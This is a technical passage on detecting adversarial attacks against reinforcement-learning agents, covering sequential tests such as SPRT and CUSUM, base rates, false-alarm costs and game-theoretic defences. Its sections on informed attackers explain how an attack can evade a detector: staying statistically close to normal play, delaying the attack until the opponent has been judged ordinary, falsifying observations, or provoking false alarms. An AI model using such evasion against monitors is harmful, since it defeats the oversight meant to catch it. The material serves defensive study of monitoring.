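Caulfield Curley and colleagues considered false alarms worse than misses, because a kicker under attack would probably lose anyway. By the runner's figures, however, misses are worse. The runner forgoes the 85 points that masking would have gained when an attack is missed, but loses only 31 to a false alarm. If the mitigation works, a miss is more harmful when the victim usually loses without it, because the victim has more to gain.

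Mistaking a harmless opponent for an adversary did no damage in Safe RL Team's version of You Shall Not Pass, where the runner won 98.4% of episodes against a randomly moving blocker and 98.8% when masked. The same mistake did do damage in Kick and Defend.

In the goalkeeper study, the researchers raised the upper threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 because they considered a wrong decision much more harmful than a slightly late one. But a late verdict of "ordinary" does not harm the kicker, because the kicker plays the same way while undecided as it does after that verdict. The upper threshold matters only because an "ordinary" verdict ends the test, which rules out a later alarm.

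The published counts fit this reading. With the lower threshold fixed, raising the upper one cannot remove a false alarm, because any score that reached the lower threshold first will still do so. The rule raised only one false alarm at 0.8, so it raised at most one at 0.7, and at least six of its seven errors there must have been attacks it declared ordinary. Raising the upper threshold to 0.8 avoided those misses and delayed only "ordinary" verdicts.

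The same argument applies to the 50 correct verdicts lost when the threshold rose again, from 0.8 to 0.9. They all concerned ordinary goalkeepers, so losing them would not have changed how the kicker played. For this agent, raising the threshold was therefore close to a pure improvement, despite the apparent trade-off between accuracy and speed. The lower threshold does involve a real trade-off, but the researchers did not report a comparison of different values for it.

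### When attacks are rare

Half of the episodes in the goalkeeper study involved an adversary. At that rate, about 97% of the activation classifier's alarms are correct. The *base rate*, the share of episodes that involve an attack, would presumably be much lower in deployment.

Suppose that one opponent in 100 is adversarial. Among 10,000 episodes, 100 are attacked and the classifier catches 92 of them, since it detects 92.4% of attacks. The other 9,900 are ordinary, but a false alarm rate of 2.6% produces 257 false alarms. Only 92 of the 349 alarms are correct, or about 26%. In general, with detection rate $d$, false alarm rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$,

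$$P(\text{adversary} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The next table combines the kicker's classifier with the runner's gains and losses from masking. The table is only an illustration, because nobody has measured both in one game. It again assumes that masking starts at the first step. The last two columns show the change in win rate, in percentage points, compared with never masking.

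| Attacked episodes | Alarms that are correct | Mask after an alarm | Always mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | +38.9 | +27.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | +7.1 | −19.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | −0.01 | −29.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | −0.7 | −30.9 |

When 1 in 100 opponents is adversarial, the share of correct alarms is just below the break-even probability of 27%, so acting on them makes almost no difference. If attacks are any rarer, the runner would do better to ignore the alarm. If more than about 82% of opponents were adversarial, the runner should mask even without an alarm.

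Acting on too many false alarms lowers the score only slightly here, by at most 0.8 points (2.6% of 31). The same error rate could be unacceptable if the response were more drastic, such as shutting the system down.

### No false alarms in 4,500 episodes

The observation classifier raised no false alarms in 4,500 ordinary episodes, but its underlying false alarm rate may still be above zero. If the rate is $f$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is $(1-f)^{4500}$. This falls to 5% when $f$ is 0.067%, which is the usual 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of episodes gives approximately the same bound.

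This is a strong result if attacks are fairly common. Even at the upper bound, 93% of alarms would be correct when one episode in 100 is attacked, and 58% when one in 1,000 is. At one in 10,000, the share could be as low as 12%, so the test was too short to show that most alarms would be correct when attacks are this rare.

The bound applies only to the three ordinary goalkeepers in the test. For goalkeepers in general, the sample size is closer to three than to 4,500, because a goalkeeper with an unusual style might set off the alarm in every episode. If three randomly chosen goalkeepers cause no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the share of all goalkeepers that would cause them is 63%. The three in the test had also supplied training data. A few episodes against each of 50 new goalkeepers would help, but more episodes against the same three would reveal little about unfamiliar ones.

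### From steps to episodes

The kicker's classifier gives at most one verdict per episode, but many detectors can raise an alarm at every time step. If the false alarm rate per step is $f$ and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If false alarms are independent across steps, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per step has a 99.3% chance of raising at least one in a 500-step episode. To keep that chance at 1%, it could raise only one false alarm in about 50,000 steps. Pintor and colleagues' driving detector has a false-alarm rate of 10% per step, which gives a 98.5% chance of at least one false alarm even in a 40-step drive.

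False alarms tend to cluster because successive steps are so similar. If they come in runs of about 50 steps, a false alarm rate of 1% per step means an average of one run in every ten 500-step episodes. About 10% of episodes would then have a false alarm, compared with 99% if errors at each step were independent. A rate per step is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the errors cluster.

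*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) reports this difficulty in reinforcement learning environments with altered sensors or dynamics. It defines the false alarm rate as the share of normal time steps with an alarm, and stresses that this rate must be very low for practical use. The rates it measured were "quite large", even though its detector accumulated evidence over time.

Accumulating evidence is still the natural remedy. The choice between the two classic methods depends on whether the opponent is adversarial from the start or an attack can begin partway through.

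### An opponent that is adversarial from the start

A goalkeeper in Kick and Defend is either adversarial or ordinary for the whole episode. For this situation, Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s. It keeps a running total of the evidence,

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{p(x_i \mid \text{adv})}{p(x_i \mid \text{ord})}$$

and stops as soon as the total crosses one of two thresholds. To keep false alarms to at most about $\alpha$ and misses to at most about $\beta$, it raises an alarm when

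$$S_t \ge \log \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

and declares the opponent ordinary when

$$S_t \le \log \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Between the two thresholds, the test waits for another step. If the steps are independent and the probabilities are correct, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer steps on average.

Suppose a weak single-step classifier flags 70% of steps against an adversary and 30% of steps against an ordinary opponent. A flagged step adds $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ to the total, and an unflagged step subtracts the same amount. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\beta = 5\%$, the thresholds are 4.55 and −2.99. The test therefore raises an alarm once flagged steps outnumber unflagged ones by six, and declares the opponent ordinary once unflagged steps outnumber flagged ones by four. If the classifier flags every step except the third, the alarm comes at step 8.

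Because the total changes in discrete amounts, the error rates are slightly lower than requested, at 0.6% false alarms and 3.4% misses. A verdict takes 14 steps on average against an adversary and 10 against an ordinary opponent.

The designer can make false alarms about 70 times rarer by raising the alarm threshold from a lead of six flagged steps to a lead of 11. The average time to a verdict under attack then rises from 14 steps to 26, which is worthwhile if the agent can survive the extra 12 steps.

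The total also gives a direct way to apply the cost rule. Under the same conditions, $e^{S_t}$ is the factor by which the evidence so far multiplies the odds of an adversary. With one adversary in 100 and the runner's gains and losses, masking pays once

$$S_t > \log\left(\frac{31}{85} \times \frac{99}{1}\right) \approx 3.6$$

or after a lead of five flagged steps. A runner that can switch masking on and off freely can simply check this condition at every step. If the response is irreversible, it may be better to wait for more evidence even after the condition holds.

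### An attack that begins midway

The sequential probability ratio test is badly suited to a backdoor that stays dormant for 200 steps, because it would usually classify the agent as normal after about ten steps and stop. If it kept adding up evidence instead, the normal steps would lower the total so much that the attack would need about 200 more steps to bring it back to zero. Averages over a whole run have the same weakness, as Wenger and colleagues showed with patrolling robots.

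*CUSUM* (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \log \frac{p(x_t \mid \text{attack})}{p(x_t \mid \text{normal})}\right)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It never makes a final decision of "normal", because an attack could still begin at the next step.

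With the classifier from the previous example, CUSUM is a counter that goes up by one for a flagged step and down by one for an unflagged step, but stops at zero. Suppose that it stands at zero when the attack begins:

| Alarm when the counter reaches | Average steps to a false alarm in normal play | Average steps to an alarm under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 687 | 13 |
| 10 | 20,900 | 23 |
| 12 | 114,000 | 28 |

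At a threshold of 6, around half of 500-step normal episodes would contain a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 10 reduces the share to about 2% and delays the detection of an attack by only ten steps. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

*Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (2021) explains that, for a fixed average time between false alarms, CUSUM minimises the worst-case average delay over all possible starting times of the attack, at least in the limit where false alarms become very rare. Under the same constraint, no procedure has the shortest average delay for every starting time.

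The counter has to drift downwards in normal play. *SafeDream* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect attacks on chatbots over several turns of conversation, converts a classifier's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations. This is practical when a classifier doesn't supply exact likelihoods, but it makes the increments average zero in harmless conversations. Without downward drift, random fluctuations can accumulate until the counter reaches the threshold. If the counter in the table went up or down with equal probability in normal play, the average time to a false alarm would be 42 steps at a threshold of 6 and only 156 at 12. A short conversation may end before this matters, but a long-running agent would have repeated false alarms.

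*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) subtracts a small margin $\delta$ as well as the normal mean, which restores the downward drift. It also adjusts the threshold during operation to reach a chosen long-run false alarm rate. The threshold should therefore rise after an alarm and fall slightly otherwise, but the published formula does the opposite, apparently because of a sign error.

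### When steps repeat one another

The error rates and delays calculated for the two tests assume that each step provides independent evidence. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the bodies move so slowly that the single-step classifier gives the same answer for ten steps in a row. Against an ordinary opponent, there is then a 30% chance that the first ten steps are all flagged. The sequential probability ratio test counts this one mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence, so its false alarm rate rises from 0.6% to 30%. CUSUM with a threshold of 6 raises a false alarm after 29 steps on average, instead of 687.

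Using only every tenth step restores independence in this example, but the first test then takes about 140 steps under attack. It is better to calculate the probability of each step given all the earlier ones, so that a repeated pose adds nothing. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* points out that CUSUM is still optimal in the limit for dependent data under suitable conditions. The probabilities must be correct, however.

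Wrong probabilities can greatly delay an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to find where a language model's text starts to contain false statements. A version that modelled the data as simple bell curves took about 41 tokens (pieces of words) to raise an alarm. A version that used a recurrent network's scores took 9 to 13, counting only the cases where it detected the error.

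Some false alarm guarantees do not require independence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) monitors whether some event, $Y = 1$, occurs in each episode, and multiplies together the factors

$$\left(\frac{r}{p_0}\right)^{Y} \left(\frac{1-r}{1-p_0}\right)^{1-Y}$$

Here $p_0$ is the highest event rate that counts as normal, and $r$ is a higher rate that would suggest an attack. The method averages the products for several values of $r$. In normal conditions, the chance that this average reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long monitoring continues.

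A kicker that meets the same goalkeeper repeatedly could apply this to the classifier's alarms. With $p_0 = 2.6\%$ and, for simplicity, a single alternative of $r = 50\%$, each episode with an alarm multiplies the total by 19.2 and each episode without one multiplies it by 0.51. For $\alpha = 1\%$ the total has to reach 100, so two alarms in a row are enough.

The chance of a false alarm must be at most $p_0$ in every episode, whatever happened in earlier ones, but the episodes need not be independent. An ordinary goalkeeper whose style regularly confuses the classifier breaks this condition. Applying the method to single steps would also break it, because poses repeat from one step to the next, so a false alarm at one step makes another much more likely at the next.

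### How the kicker's rule compares

The rule of Caulfield Curley and colleagues averages the classifier's last 35 outputs. Like the sequential probability ratio test, it has two thresholds with an undecided zone between them, and its first verdict is final. But the kicker's classifier is a recurrent network, so each output already depends on the whole episode so far. Averaging the outputs is therefore safer than adding them up as if they were independent evidence, which would count the early steps many times.

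If the outputs were accurate probabilities, a single one would contain the same information as Wald's running total. The classifier trained on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary episodes, so an output of 0.05 would mean odds of 19 to 1 in favour of an adversary. With one adversary in 100, those odds fall to about 0.19 to 1, or a probability of 16%, which is too low to justify masking at the runner's costs. The lower threshold would have to be about 0.027. However, the classifier trained only on complete episodes, so its early outputs may not be accurate probabilities. A designer would have to check them against recorded play before setting the threshold this way.

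The researchers found their thresholds by trial, without a target for either kind of error. Wald's formulas would let them choose the error rates first, but would not guarantee those rates because the steps are correlated. For this kicker, measuring the errors on new episodes is probably better, as long as those episodes include unfamiliar goalkeepers.

Some evidence also suggests that the recurrent network is not essential. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a flexible classifier that scored each token separately achieved most of the recurrent network's improvement over a simple linear method. Accumulating the random forest's single-step predictions with a sequential test might therefore bring results for the kicker closer to the recurrent network's than the forest's 71% accuracy suggests.

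The undecided zone could also trigger a further check. *SafeDream* runs one whenever the total enters a "gray zone" just below its alarm threshold, instead of waiting for the next turn. An agent with a slow but accurate second detector could likewise run it only on doubtful cases.

### Putting a price on delay

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) treats the delay and the false alarm rate as two functions of the same threshold, which turns the choice into an optimisation problem. Suppose that a false alarm costs as much as 50 steps of undetected attack, and that an attack begins once in every 10,000 steps. With the counter from the CUSUM example, the costs per 10,000 steps are:

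| Threshold | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 728.1 | 13.1 | 741.2 |
| 10 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 47.0 |
| 12 | 4.4 | 28.1 | 32.5 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 33.1 | 33.9 |

The total is lowest at a threshold of about 12. Setting the threshold somewhat too high raises the total very little, while setting it too low raises the total a lot. If attacks were 100 times rarer, delay would add proportionally less to the total, and the best threshold would be higher.

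A detector can also learn this trade-off from penalties. *Online Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grid* (2018) trained one with reinforcement learning, using a penalty for a false alarm and another for each step of delay. Raising the relative penalty for a false alarm tenfold increased the average time to a false alarm from about 0.95 million steps to 7.9 million.

A constant penalty per step of delay is too simple if the harm becomes irreversible. The runner, for example, can recover from a bad step but not from a fall. The smart-grid study partly accounts for this by setting a maximum acceptable delay and counting any later alarm as a miss.

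An average delay that leaves out misses, like the one Kazari and colleagues reported in 2025, can also be misleading. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, the recurrent detector looked fastest, with an average delay of 9.0 tokens, when it caught only 19% of the errors. At a setting that caught 32%, the average was 13.3 tokens. The study therefore also reports an average that counts each miss as the longest possible delay.

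When an alarm must come within a few steps, the quality of the single-step classifier matters more than the threshold. The Atari agents in Guo and Huang's tests failed after as few as seven harmful steps. To raise an alarm in under seven steps on average, the example counter would need a threshold of 3, and would then raise a false alarm about every three seconds at 15 steps per second. With a classifier that flagged 90% of harmful steps and 10% of normal ones, the counter could use a threshold of 4. It would then detect an attack in about five steps and raise a false alarm about once every ten minutes.

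## Attackers who know about the detector

A detector's measured error rates hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for attacks it misses or for ways to set off false alarms.

### Why a high detection rate is not enough

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks of nine kinds and 10% of attacks of a tenth kind. Its average detection rate across the ten kinds is about 90%, but an attacker who can choose will use the tenth kind and get caught only 10% of the time. Security therefore depends on the worst attack that somebody could find, rather than on the average over the test set.

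Hiding an attack can make it weaker, so the hardest attack to detect isn't always the worst. But a weaker attack can do more damage on average if it evades the detector more often. If an attack lowers the victim's score by 100 points and the detector stops 99% of attempts, the average loss is 1 point. If an attack lowers the score by 40 points and gets past the detector 80% of the time, the average loss is 32 points.

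*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) counts a detected attack as harmless, which can overstate the detector's benefit because a real alarm may come after the damage. The paper's detector had a false alarm rate of 3% and caught nearly all the older attacks tested, but it rarely caught attacks designed to avoid detection. Some attacks published in 2025 and 2026 have also lowered measured detection rates.

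A *threat model* states what the attacker controls and knows. Each detector below depends on an assumption that an attacker might be able to break.

| Detector | What the attacker controls | What the detector relies on | Tested with an attacker that takes it into account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker's classifier | The goalkeeper's actions | Accurate observations | No |
| Visual foresight | The screen image | A prediction network that the attack does not fool | No |
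| Curvature detector | The screen image | An attack that stops near a local minimum of the loss | Yes |
| MLAH | The observations | Genuine rewards | No |
| PolicyGuard | The victim's training | A clean environment for recording normal play | Yes |
| Team members' detector | One member's actions or observations | Healthy teammates that know or can infer that member's actions | Yes |

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report that their curvature detector remained effective against attacks optimised to circumvent it, although its detection rates fell. The results of such tests also depend on whether the attacker or the defender adapts last. Guo and Huang let the defender adapt last by refitting PolicyGuard after the attacker had finished. If a detector stays fixed after deployment, the attacker can adapt last, as happened when Gleave and colleagues found new adversaries for their retrained runners.

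### A limit on hiding

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the trajectories that the victim sees in normal play, and $Q$ their distribution under attack. The *total variation distance* between them is

$$d = \max_A \big[\,Q(A) - P(A)\,\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\tau} \big|Q(\tau) - P(\tau)\big|$$

where $\tau$ is a single trajectory and $A$ can be any set of trajectories. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no trajectory in common.

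A detector divides the possible trajectories into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. If $A$ is the set that raises an alarm, then $Q(A)$ is the detection rate and $P(A)$ is the false alarm rate. It follows that

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false alarm rate} + d$$

If $d$ is 0.1, for example, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 11% of attacks, however good its network or training data. Conversely, some detector always achieves a gap of exactly $d$, so an attack with a large $d$ is detectable in principle, though a particular classifier may still miss it.

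Win rates give a lower bound on $d$. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary wins 86% of episodes and an ordinary opponent wins 47%. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the opponent wins would therefore detect 86% of adversarial episodes and raise false alarms in 47% of ordinary ones. If the trajectory shows who won, $d$ over a whole episode is at least the difference between these rates, 0.39.

That rule would be useless in a single episode, because the alarm comes after the runner has lost, but it works better against an opponent that returns. If the runner plays 20 independent episodes against the same opponent and raises an alarm when the opponent wins at least 15, it catches 95% of such adversaries with a false alarm rate of about 1%. However, an honest blocker that wins 86% of the time would set off the same alarm. The minimum of 0.39 applies to the distance from one ordinary opponent,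 not from every legitimate one.

In the talk by Gleave and colleagues, the win rates in Kick and Defend were 93% for the adversary and 80% for an ordinary goalkeeper. That difference requires a distance of only 0.13. The existing adversaries are much easier to detect than they need to be. The kicker's observation classifier caught 90% of them without a false alarm, which suggests a distance of about 0.9.

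If a goalkeeper could win 93% of episodes at a distance of 0.13, a detector with a 2.6% false alarm rate would catch it at most 15.6% of the time. Nobody has shown that such a goalkeeper exists, but the win rates don't rule it out.

### Why the alarm may still come too late

The minimum of 0.39 covers the whole episode, including its end. Let $d_t$ be the distance after the first $t$ steps. This distance never falls as $t$ grows, because later steps only add information, but it can stay at zero until shortly before the victim loses. If a blocker moved exactly like an ordinary one for 150 steps, no detector could do better than guessing during those steps.

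An attacker could also spread the difference over many steps. The distance over the whole episode is at most the sum of the average distances added at each step, so a 200-step episode needs an average of only about 0.002 per step to reach 0.39. At such a step, a detector that judged only the newest observation and action would have a detection rate at most 0.2 percentage points above its false alarm rate. A method that accumulates evidence, such as CUSUM, could still detect the attack, but perhaps only after the runner has fallen.

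### When the observations are false

The argument from win rates fails if the victim's record does not show the true outcome. An attacker who falsifies observations can in principle lower the victim's true return while leaving the distribution of the victim's record unchanged, so that $d$ is 0.

Franzmeyer and colleagues demonstrated in simulated control tasks that falsified observations can look close to normal, both to a detector and to human viewers, while the victim earns less. They state the limit in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of total variation. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects the two:

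$$d \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02, for example, means that $d$ is at most 0.1.

The natural remedy is a measurement the attacker cannot alter, such as the genuine rewards that MLAH receives. If an operator learned the true winner of each episode through a separate channel, the 20-episode rule would work again even if everything the runner observed was false. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that software defences alone may not be enough, and recommend better protection for the channels that carry observations.

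### Choosing at random when to mask

A defender can also prepare for an informed attacker by acting unpredictably. Suppose that the runner in You Shall Not Pass has no detector and instead masks the opponent's position in a randomly chosen share $q$ of episodes. By the win rates that Gleave and colleagues measured, the runner wins

$$14 + 85q \ \text{ percent against the adversary,} \qquad 53 - 31q \ \text{ percent against the ordinary opponent.}$$

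The runner's win rates against the two opponents are equal, at 42.6%, when $q$ is about 0.34. An attacker who knows $q$, but not which episodes the runner will mask in, cannot push the runner below 42.6% with either opponent. If the runner never masks, the attacker can hold it to 14% by sending the adversary, and if it always masks, to 22% by sending the ordinary opponent.

The attacker's best reply is to send the adversary in about 27% of episodes, the rate at which masking breaks even. This strategy and the runner's random masking form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. This holds only for these two opponents, and an adversary trained against the randomly masking runner might do better than both.

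### A detector trained against an adapting attacker

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) look for an equilibrium of this kind in a much larger game. Navigation apps rely partly on data from users' phones, so an attacker can report traffic jams that don't exist and send drivers on worse routes.

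This study uses deep reinforcement learning to train the attacker and the detector, but not the vehicles. At each intersection, the vehicles choose a road at random under a fixed rule that favours shorter expected journeys.

The attacker can add to the reported travel time of any road. The detector receives only the reported times, including a short history, and decides at every step whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm blocks all further false data. The detector tries to minimise

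$$\sum_{r} s_r T_r + C_f\,|F|$$

where $s_r$ is the number of vehicles making trip $r$, $T_r$ is how long the trip takes, $|F|$ is the number of false alarms and $C_f$ is the cost of each. The attacker tries to maximise the total travel time, which is the first term.

The training method, called policy space response oracles, builds up a collection of strategies for each side:

1. Start with an attacker that does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm.
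2. Train a new attacker against the current mix of detectors.
3. Train a new detector against the current mix of attackers.
4. Add both to the collections and compute the equilibrium, which gives the probability with which each side should use each of its strategies.
5. Repeat until the result settles.

Each new detector is trained against a mix of attackers, so it is less likely to specialise in the latest one and get worse at detecting the others. The runner that was retrained only against its adversary got worse against ordinary opponents.

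Eghtesad and colleagues tested the method on two artificial road networks and a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. They compared the attacker with two simpler attack methods. They compared the detector with an anomaly detector that fits a normal distribution to travel times recorded without attacks and raises an alarm when recent times are too unlikely under that distribution.

| Network | Increase in travel time under the trained attack, with the trained detector | Trained detector's advantage over the best alternative | Trained attacker's advantage over the best alternative |
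|---|---|---|---|
| 6 intersections, 16 roads | 35% | 4% | 19% |
| 20 intersections, 55 roads | 24% | 34% | 11% |
| Sioux Falls (24 intersections, 76 roads) | 38% | 14% | 22% |

The paper's wording is slightly ambiguous, but the first column of percentages appears to show the increase over normal traffic. The conclusion puts this increase at 34% and the detector's advantage at 22%, but these figures do not correctly summarise the detailed results.

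The trained detector had not been trained on the two simpler attacks, but they still caused less delay against it than the trained attack did. This is better evidence of security than a high score on familiar attacks, which is the only evidence for the kicker's classifier. But the strongest attack still slowed traffic by a quarter or more, even in a simulation where a correct alarm immediately stops all the false data.

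The equilibrium is also only approximate. The method is guaranteed to reach a true equilibrium only if each new strategy is the best possible reply to the other side, and deep reinforcement learning cannot ensure that. The "worst-case" attacker is therefore only the worst one that training found. The significance tests use 64 episodes with already trained strategies, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

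Eghtesad and colleagues treat the penalty for false alarms as depending only on the detector's strategy, which would make the game equivalent to a zero-sum game. By their own definition, however, an alarm is false only if no attack is under way, so the penalty also depends on the attacker. A detector that faced only constant attacks could raise an alarm at the first step without ever being penalised, so it can learn to avoid false alarms only from attack-free periods. The main results are travel times, not false alarm rates, so it is unclear how the detector would perform in a city where attacks are rare.

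### Penalising an adversary for being recognised

Caulfield Curley and colleagues proposed a similar contest for Kick and Defend but did not test it. During training, the adversarial goalkeeper would lose reward whenever a classifier recognised it. They expect the goalkeeper to learn something like feinting in sport instead of contorting on the ground. The improved adversary could then help train a better victim, and so on in an "arms race".

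The goalkeeper might escape detection by playing more like an ordinary one, which would limit the extra harm it does. This is mostly what happened in the team study, where attackers that were harder to detect usually did less damage. Alternatively, the goalkeeper might find behaviour that the classifier doesn't recognise but that still makes the kicker fail. This would reveal a weakness in the classifier and provide examples for retraining it.

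The experiment would need to keep retraining the classifier, since testing against a fixed one would show only whether that one detector can be beaten. This looks feasible. At about eight hours per adversary, ten rounds against one kicker would take about 80 hours, plus the time to retrain the classifier. The routing study suggests keeping both ordinary goalkeepers and all the earlier adversarial ones in the training mix.

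### Alarms provoked on purpose

An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. Rusert (2025) showed in *RedHerring Attack* that, for text classifiers, this can lower a detector's accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points while the classifier it protects remains accurate. A simple check of the classifier's confidence restored much of the detector's lost accuracy.

Masking may create a similar opening in the robot games, though this is an inference from how the defence works, not a reported result. In the defence by Caulfield Curley and colleagues, the kicker masks the goalkeeper's position for the rest of the episode once it raises an alarm. The goalkeeper could therefore behave like an adversary until the alarm, then get up and play normally against a kicker that can no longer see where the goalkeeper is.

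If an ordinary blocker could provoke masking at the start without weakening its own play, the runner's win rate would fall from 53% to 22%, well below the 42.6% it could get without a detector by masking at random. In practice, provoking the alarm would put the opponent at a disadvantage. The kicker's classifier takes around 90 steps to recognise an adversary, and a goalkeeper that spends those steps on the ground may concede a goal. A faster detector would help against real attacks, but it would also make false alarms easier to provoke by reducing this disadvantage.

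The kicker's first verdict is final, so an opponent could also play normally until the classifier declared it ordinary and then attack. Continued monitoring would address both problems, because the kicker could respond to a late alarm and could stop masking when the opponent's play returned to normal. The kicker would need fairly strong evidence for each switch, or an opponent could make it switch back and forth.

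The observation classifier can easily continue monitoring during masking, since it can receive the true observations while the policy receives the masked ones. Monitoring with the activation classifier is harder because masking removes the goalkeeper's movements from the input that produces the activations. It would need a second copy of the policy network, used only for monitoring, that processes the true observations.
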